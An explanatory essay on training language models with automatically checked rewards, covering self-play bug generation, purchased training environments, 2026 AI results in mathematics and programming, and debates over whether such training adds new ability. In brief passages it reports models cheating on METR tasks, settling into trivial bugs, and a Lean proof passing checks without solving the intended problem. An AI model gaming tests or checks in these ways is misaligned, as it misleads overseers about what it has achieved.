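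The model first creates a bug. It explores a project, works out how to run its tests, then removes code or undoes an earlier improvement. It also weakens or removes tests so they no longer catch the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the tests originally passed, that enough of them fail once the bug is added, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The same model is then given the original versions of the tests it weakened or removed and has to repair the code until they pass. A failed repair can become a new problem that combines the original bug with the mistakes made in the repair.

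The reward for setting a bug is the *Absolute Zero* formula multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it ranks problems in the same order. A bug that fails the checks scores −1. The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of repairing real software. Throughout training it stayed ahead of a version that trained on human-written bug reports and tests in the same repositories. It also did better than a version that trained only on bugs from earlier rounds, which supports the view that fresh problems matter. But Wei and colleagues had to tell the bug-setting model what kinds of damage to do, because with a plain instruction it settled into making trivial one-line bugs. People had also written the projects and the tests that made the bugs checkable.

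A common failure of self-play is that the problem-setter keeps producing similar problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls one form of this a "diversity illusion", in which the problems look different but exercise the same skill. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the problem-setter stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that measuring how varied the wording is does not detect this.

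*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more drastic failure. A model had to predict the output of programs it had written, and its accuracy started at about 14%. When the researchers admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%. When they admitted nearly everything, it fell below 1%, even if Python still marked the answers, because the pool had filled with programs whose output varied from run to run and no prediction could be reliably right. With the strict check, the model improved even when its reward was only agreement with its own other answers. Checking the problems therefore mattered more in this experiment than checking the answers. Even so, learning levelled off when the problem-setter stopped producing novel problems.

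Self-play can work outside programming where software can compute the answer. In *GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model set itself questions about satellite images, such as how many buildings there are or which is largest, and a program computed the answers from outlines of the objects. Average scores rose by 5.5 points for one starting model and 1.9 for another. In fields where software can't check answers, the model setting the problems has no success rate to aim for, and *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes difficulty there as "ill-defined".

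### How much small experiments show

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could find its own training problems for chip design. Each task paired a written specification with a hidden program that defined the correct behaviour. The model had to write a circuit design that behaved the same way, and automatic tests compared the design with the program.

The model started with 60 tasks. After some training, it reviewed its failures, searched for public software related to its weaknesses and turned it into new tasks. To check a task, a separate session of the model wrote its own version of the program from the specification alone. If the two versions behaved differently, the specification was probably unclear or one version was wrong, so the task went back for repair. Five rounds of this added 100 tasks.

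| Training | Updates | Test score | Designs correct out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.0% | 33 |
| 60 starting tasks only | 18 | 58.3% | 35 |
| Fixed pool of 540 tasks | 40 | 73.3% | 44 |
| 60 starting tasks plus 100 acquired | 18 | 75.0% | 45 |

The model that found its own tasks performed about as well as the one with the large fixed pool; its lead of one design out of 60 is too small to be meaningful. Its lead of ten designs over the model that kept repeating the starting tasks is more convincing, especially since both had the same number of updates. This suggests that well-chosen problems can replace a larger, less selective pool.

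The experiment is much weaker evidence about training the strongest models, called frontier models. The trained model had 27 billion parameters, and two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 85.0% and 88.3% on the same test without this training. The trained model was therefore catching up on skills that other models already had, using programs that people had already written. A frontier model needs problems at the edge of what any model can do, and in some subjects few people can write them. The experiment also lasted only eighteen updates, so it can't show whether the method would still find useful tasks after thousands.

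The other self-play and generated-environment experiments are also limited by small models and fairly short runs. They are good evidence about mechanisms, such as the value of variety and of rejecting broken problems, because they change one thing and hold the rest constant. AlphaProof shows that automatically produced problems can support training on a much larger scale, but only in a field where Lean can check everything.

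### The trade in environments

AI companies also pay people to build environments. A typical one might include a working copy of an office program, a list of tasks to do in it and software that checks whether each task has been done. TechCrunch (2025), in *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, named the data companies Surge and Mercor and the start-up Mechanize among the suppliers. It reported that Mechanize was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000 to build them. It also cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That discussion suggests that free repositories and self-play were not meeting the whole demand.

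The data loop is therefore only partly automatic. Software now writes and marks most of the attempts, but people still do much of the work of deciding what is worth attempting and how to recognise success. This takes far less labour than marking every attempt, because one environment can be used for millions of them. AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements, but even it relied on 2,500 translations by experts and 791 examples of how to vary a problem.

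Purchased environments lose their training value as the model masters the tasks, so the company has to buy or generate harder ones. The cost per useful problem could fall if models become good at building these tasks themselves, but it will rise if each new level of difficulty needs scarcer experts. In that case, the company will have to spend more of its revenue from programming on finding new problems.

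## How far have mathematics and programming advanced?

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students have nine hours to solve six problems, and for years the contest was the usual target for AI in mathematics. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI trained a model to write formal proofs of increasingly hard theorems, and the model solved two problems adapted from the IMO. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion geometry program solved four of that year's six problems, a result Asterisk describes as silver-medal standard. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days of computing.

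A year later, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal. OpenAI's model worked under conditions much closer to the students'. According to Asher (2025), it used no tools, internet access or Lean and had about as much time as the contestants, though it was unclear how much computing power it used. In Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, a mathematician points out that such models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, which no student can do. The IMO's president said that the organisers could not validate the methods or rule out human involvement. In a parallel test, none of five publicly available models produced a completely correct solution.

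By late 2026, e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reported that AI was getting full marks in international competitions. These contests could no longer distinguish the best models, and they had never measured research ability. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that even with an IMO gold medal, he could not help the research mathematicians he met at Cambridge.

### Research problems

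Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the FrontierMath benchmark from problems that mathematicians wrote for it, with answers that software can check. When Tier 4, its hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had corrected errors in the benchmark in June 2026, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the correction is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

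Somebody already knew the answer to every Tier 4 problem. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 came closer to research because it required complete proofs of ten specialised results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI said that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* adds that OpenAI had been confident in one attempt that turned out to be wrong, and that its researchers had sometimes prompted the model to refine its reasoning.

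In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) observed that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI had also claimed that there had been no progress on the main result of any of the problems for at least a decade, but experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

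A fixed list of problems avoids the difficulty Willison raised because the failures count too. Epoch compiled a list of 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%. The same model had solved nearly all of Tier 4, whose problems have known answers, so its score there was a poor guide to its success rate on open problems.

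### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted in an evaluation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only results it judged significant, so the real rate may be somewhat higher.

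OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts cover a wide range of subjects. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. One claim in combinatorics is that five colours are too few to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

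About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to the repository's own figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. The formalised results include one of the most important, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The positions of the function's zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie.

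The unformalised results depend on human reviewers, who soon found mistakes. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in one case only to correct an outdated citation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs that Lean has not checked will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

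Even for the formalised results, somebody has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so. They were less worried about the zeta result, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

A similar issue affected OpenAI's best-known earlier result. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the proof in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, and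 OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

### October to November 2026

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in any number of dimensions. It also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast an algorithm can solve certain logic problems. OpenAI published both, the second with a Lean proof. Two of the researchers who first proposed the hypothesis agreed to examine the disproof, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the reviewers stressed their participation did not certify that it was correct.

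The third claim was that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI said this result included part of another Millennium Prize problem. After the Lean code appeared, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the official problem statement excludes this kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish the resulting theory's properties. A proof can therefore pass Lean's checks without solving the problem people wanted solved. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that the assessments so far mainly check whether the code matches the written claims, and that assessments of OpenAI's other physics results are very incomplete.

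Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis places all the disputed zeros on a single line, so proving it goes much further than October's result. He supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional proof, which would be too long for anyone to check. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's core checker exists in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The hypothesis is also short to state, which leaves less room for the kind of mismatch that complicated Yang–Mills.

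Translating existing proofs into Lean has also become much faster. According to Quanta Magazine, a Meta project that claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks was still full of errors in May 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Each correctly translated theorem is also a new training problem with a reliable verifier, so faster translation eases the shortage of training problems in mathematics.

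### Programming

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 human-reviewed tasks from the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of them in August 2024, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of frontier models' programming ability, partly because its audit showed that models had seen some of the problems in training.

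A newer benchmark, MirrorCode, has longer tasks. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on it, described it on an Epoch AI podcast. The model receives a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves identically. It can run the original on any input to see the exact output required. The tasks range from small utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines.

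In trials before the benchmark's release, the best models reproduced a program of about 16,000 lines that converts formatted text into web pages. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer working without AI would need several weeks to do the same. The models made progress on the largest programs but had not finished them, even after producing up to about a billion tokens. He suspected they would succeed with more tokens. Many of the original programs are public, so a model may have seen some of their code in pre-training even though the test withholds it.

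MirrorCode resembles the paid work of moving software from one programming language to another. AI agents ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the language Rust in 11 days. In such work, the existing program shows what the new one should do, and its tests can check much of the result. A customer who wants a new product usually has no such program or tests. Adamczewski therefore asks only what AI can do when people tell it very precisely what they want.

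METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to put programming tasks of all sizes on one scale. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* were four hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These lengths are how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

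| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. Since 2019, it had doubled about every 196 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series cannot be used to tell whether the faster pace continued after spring 2026. Models can also distort the measurements by cheating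 on tasks.

### How much of this is due to RLVR?

The clearest evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after training. R1-Zero's AIME score rose roughly fivefold, and Wu and colleagues' chip-design model had a smaller gain. These experiments show that RLVR can produce large gains on problems with checkable answers, but neither involved a 2026 frontier model.

The timing of progress also fits, though less closely. On the same podcast, Epoch's Greg Burnham said that reasoning models suddenly saturated some mathematics benchmarks when they arrived. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and the full release of o1 in December 2024. It rose by about 25 points in the next 21 months, ending with GPT-6 Astra.

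Epoch estimates that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but OpenAI didn't release the first version of o1 until five months after that date. The estimated date could easily be off by a few months because it is based on a limited number of leading models. Some of the acceleration may also have begun with ordinary improvements to models that did not use RLVR.

Better base models could explain some of the progress in mathematics and programming. Burnham pointed to an earlier jump around GPT-4, before reasoning models existed, when models mastered many of the easier language tasks. Self-play results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also works better on a stronger starting model. When a company changes the base model and the later training together, no one can tell from a higher score how much each contributed.

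Companies also now use much more computing for each answer. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score by about 16 points with no further training. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, according to e15, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that would be about a hundred years of work by a single agent. But the typical October result used far less computing, so scale can't explain all the October results. Computing also isn't completely separate from reinforcement learning as an explanation, because reinforcement learning led R1-Zero to reason at greater length, which takes more computing.

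Tools can change a programming score just as much. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it reported that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software that helped it search and edit the code. Some of the rise in SWE-bench scores since then must therefore come from better tools, and some probably comes from problems the models had already seen. Such prior exposure is a much weaker explanation for the results in mathematics, because the training data could not have contained a finished proof of an open problem. A model could still have read most of the necessary ideas, as two of the August results showed.

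It is also unclear whether some of these results came from RLVR. The 2025 olympiad proofs were in ordinary language, which neither Lean nor an answer key can check. OpenAI might have trained the model on problems with checkable answers and relied on the skill carrying over to proofs, or it might have used another model as judge. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told The Washington Post that a general model with no fine-tuning for mathematics had solved an eighty-year-old Erdős problem. His account rules out a specialised mathematics model but gives little indication of how much mathematics the general training included.

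The companies could settle much of this but have published little of the information needed to do so. OpenAI said in September that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. That suggests training mattered, but it doesn't show which kind. OpenAI did not name the model behind the October manuscripts, and it published the prompts for only ten results. Sutherland has asked it to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, which would make its success rate hard to interpret.

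RLVR is very probably a major cause of the progress on problems with definite answers, because DeepSeek obtained such a large gain without changing the base model. How much it contributed to the 2026 research results is unknown. To estimate that, an outsider would need scores for the same frontier base model with and without RLVR, using the same tools and computing per answer. OpenAI's October release included compute estimates and the number of problems attempted, but not that comparison.

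## Does repeated training on checked answers keep adding ability?

RLVR raised R1-Zero's score on competition problems about fivefold, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems that used to be beyond it or became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The difference matters for the data loop because training that only improves reliability will stop helping once the model solves every problem within its reach on the first attempt.

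### One attempt and many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k for values of *k* into the hundreds. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

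Training can raise a model's accuracy on the first attempt while lowering its chance of solving some problems in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.1%. Average accuracy on the first attempt rises from 3% to 45%. Given 256 attempts, both versions are almost certain to solve A, but the base model has a 92% chance of solving B and the trained model only 23%.

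In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. In a check of only two problems, the base model was about as likely to produce the trained model's solutions as its own typical ones, which suggests that training had selected from solutions the base model could already produce.

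With hundreds of attempts, a model can also get a numerical answer right by luck. To rule this out, the researchers checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. For 24 of 25 school word problems that the base model rarely got right, at least one solution had correct reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where luck is less likely because a solution has to pass every test.

By contrast, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model however many attempts both were given. The small model therefore had room to learn more than RLVR had taught it.

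The gain in reliability still matters. Even with a verifier to pick out the right answer, 256 attempts cost 256 times as much as one. Reliability can also turn into new ability on long tasks. If all 20 steps of a job must succeed, raising each step's success rate from 90% to 99% raises the whole job's from 12% to 82%. The weak claim, that checkable work earns enough to keep investment going, can still be true given Yue and colleagues' result.

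The result is worse for the data loop. A problem whose pass rate falls from 1% to 0.1% contributes almost nothing to GRPO training, and the model has the most to learn from these hard problems.

### Cases where training widened the range

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Liu and colleagues reported that it did in ProRL, a 2025 project in which a model trained for roughly 2,000 steps and learned to solve a broader range of problems. One of the programming models in Yue and colleagues' comparison had trained for 832 steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do, provided the training presents problems in a planned order, called a curriculum.

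In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in the same set of experiments. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family on 48,000 mathematics problems, then allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Their results usually matched those of Yue and colleagues, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model could rarely do, the Qwen model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The Gemma model also solved more BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts, even though its first-attempt accuracy fell.

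Whether the Qwen model's range grew or shrank also depended on the training problems. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, its range moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the other after training on mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems. All these runs lasted only 200 steps, which is too short to test ProRL's claim about long training.

The base model's initial score probably explains much of the difference. If the model already solves nearly every problem within 1,024 attempts, its score has almost no room to rise, and losing a method will lower it. A model that solves only a third of the problems has plenty of room to improve. A method that works once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024. If training makes that method ten times as common, the chance rises to 64%, so the model can appear to have gained an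 ability it already had. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that shifting probability between existing strategies can be enough to widen the range of problems solved on one benchmark and narrow it on another.

They also had a language model sort the answers to 240 questions by approach, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is usually much faster. Some of these approaches may have been rare in the base model rather than new, since an approach it uses 5% of the time would be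 missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time.

The evidence favours a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' claim. In experiments of this size, RLVR mostly shifts probability between methods that the model can already produce, including some very rare ones. But whether a method counts as rare or absent depends on how many attempts are feasible. A proof of an open problem might use only familiar steps, but in an order that the base model would produce once in a trillion attempts. If a trained model could find this proof in a few hundred attempts, it would have a new ability for a mathematician's purposes. Nobody has published such a comparison between the base and trained versions of a frontier model, and neither Yue's group nor Cheng's used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

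### Random rewards and majority votes

If training mostly brings out what a model already has, the verifier may account for less of the improvement in scores than it appears to. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by giving out rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, the 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Models from two other families, Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing from random rewards.

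Random rewards are equally likely to credit right and wrong answers, so their effects on the model should cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move the model. With the limit at 20%, a token with a probability of 2% earns no further credit once it passes 2.4%. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because it would have to pass 108%. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing code that it never ran. This habit is associated with better mathematics scores in that model, and random rewards raised its frequency from 65% of answers to over 90%.

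Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found gains on Qwen but not on Llama, and suggests that Qwen had seen the test problems in pre-training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are.

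Part of the gain may not come from learning, because the starting score was probably too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points out that the test used a prompt format that didn't suit the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reported that, without any training, one irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

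Contamination can't be the full explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied RLVR to saved versions of one OLMo-2 model from different stages of its training, using newly generated arithmetic problems. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones did little. Once the model had begun a further stage of training on selected, task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains. Two versions that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a model's current score can be a poor guide to how much RLVR will improve it.

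Many of the most striking figures in that study come from the best of several runs. In one experiment, the best of 16 random-reward runs took a model from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best run also requires checking the model's answers, which reintroduces the information about correctness that random rewards leave out.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition too recent for the model to have seen, and that on one uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. So the verifier matters, but a rise in an older Qwen model's score on an older benchmark is weak evidence that the verifier caused the improvement. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new method on several model families and comparing it with random rewards.

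A majority vote is a less extreme substitute for a verifier. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes largely cancel out across a batch. One reason they do so little harm is that, in a batch of the usual size, training on a problem contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest comes from training on the other problems in the batch.

This even lets a model correct mistakes in its own most common answers. Before training, the most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on votes on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

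Training on true answers still did better than voting. The difference was small for first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, which rose by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 with voting. It was larger for the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers, which rose by 9.9 points with true answers and only 2.6 with voting. Most of the gain in reliability therefore needed no verifier. The verifier mattered more for changing which answer the model gives most often, and that is closer to what people mean by learning something new. These training runs were short and used a single Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

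### Whether the gains compound

Suppose the first round of training adds 10 points to a model's score on an open-ended scale, and each later round adds *q* times as many points as the round before, where *q* is fixed. Over many rounds, the total gain approaches 10/(1 − *q*) points if *q* is below one, and grows without limit if *q* is one or more.

| Fraction kept each round | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
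|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 21.9 | 32.4 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | none |

After three rounds, a process that will stop at 33 points is only about five points behind one that will reach 100. Most published experiments run for two or three rounds, or for one short period of continuous training, so they are weak evidence of the eventual total. The fraction will probably change too. It falls if the model uses up its problems or loses its less common methods, and it can recover when developers supply new problems or a better base model.

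The best measurements of levelling off come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the question. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly, and tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results fit this curve:

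*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the model's pass rate at the start, *R* is its pass rate after an amount of computing *C*, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the amount that achieves half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, doubling the computing from *C*mid takes the model from 50% of its eventual gain to 67%, and further doublings take it to 80%, 89% and 94%. Eventually, each doubling adds about half as much as the one before. In the table's terms, that is a fraction of 0.5 per round, with each round using twice as much computing as the last.

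The levelling off is partly built in, because a curve of this shape always has a ceiling and a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The height of the ceiling and how well the curve predicts it are more informative. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a ceiling of 61% on the held-back problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The whole run had about three and a half times as many steps as ProRL, so the levelling off was not simply a result of stopping early.

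The ceiling can move, however. Using a more precise number format in the last layer of the network raised it from 52% to 61%, and the choice of training formula also made a large difference. Several popular refinements, such as changing the order of the problems, affected how fast the model approached the ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling itself. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

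Khatri and colleagues' equation applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, but an AI company changes both. Progress can continue, even though the gains from training each model level off, if every new base model has a higher ceiling and there are always new problems of the right difficulty. The company then has to pay for better base models as well as more reinforcement learning, so the data loop depends more on the funding loop.

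The log-linear pattern that Amodei described is somewhat more hopeful. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 10 points, then going from one unit of computing to two adds 3.0 points, going from two to three adds 1.8, and going from nine to ten adds about 0.5. The gains keep shrinking, but the total has no limit. Over a short stretch, the two curves can look alike. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the early part of their training runs, and how well each predicted the later part depended on the training problems and the test. Frontier companies have not published their own curves, so outsiders cannot yet tell which one describes their training.

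Loss of variety is one reason to expect the fraction to fall. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choices more random until they were as varied as the base model's. Given many attempts at each problem, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped only slightly. Extra randomness is an inefficient way to recover a method that training has made very improbable.

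Without a software verifier, a model has to judge its own answers, and the gains depend on whether it judges better than it solves. If a model is right 40% of the time but 60% of the answers it accepts are right, training on the accepted answers can help. If only 40% of them are right, the filter has added nothing. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Song and colleagues, measured this difference on school word problems. A negative gap means that the model's judgement made its selection of answers worse. For the Qwen-1.5 family, with three ways of judging combined, the relative gap was −1.4% for the smallest model, 9.1% at 7 billion parameters, −5.6% at 14 billion and 6.1% at 72 billion. These models are old, but the irregular results are a reason not to assume that a bigger model is automatically a better judge of its own work.

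### How much a single verdict can teach

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford thinks that the cost of reinforcement learning will stop its growth. In pre-training, a model learns from every token, because the text always contains the right next one. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before the verifier returns a yes or no, which gives it at most one bit of information. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning reduced the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

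Ord's second argument rests on OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. A company can improve such a model's score by training it longer with reinforcement learning or by letting it reason longer when it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates that a gain requiring 100 times as much computing per answer would typically take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The online version, *How well does RL scale*, applies this to the jumps between generations of GPT models, each of which took about 100 times as much pre-training as the last. Earlier estimates suggested that matching one such jump through longer reasoning would take about 1,000 times as much computing per answer. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, Ord estimates that the same jump would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

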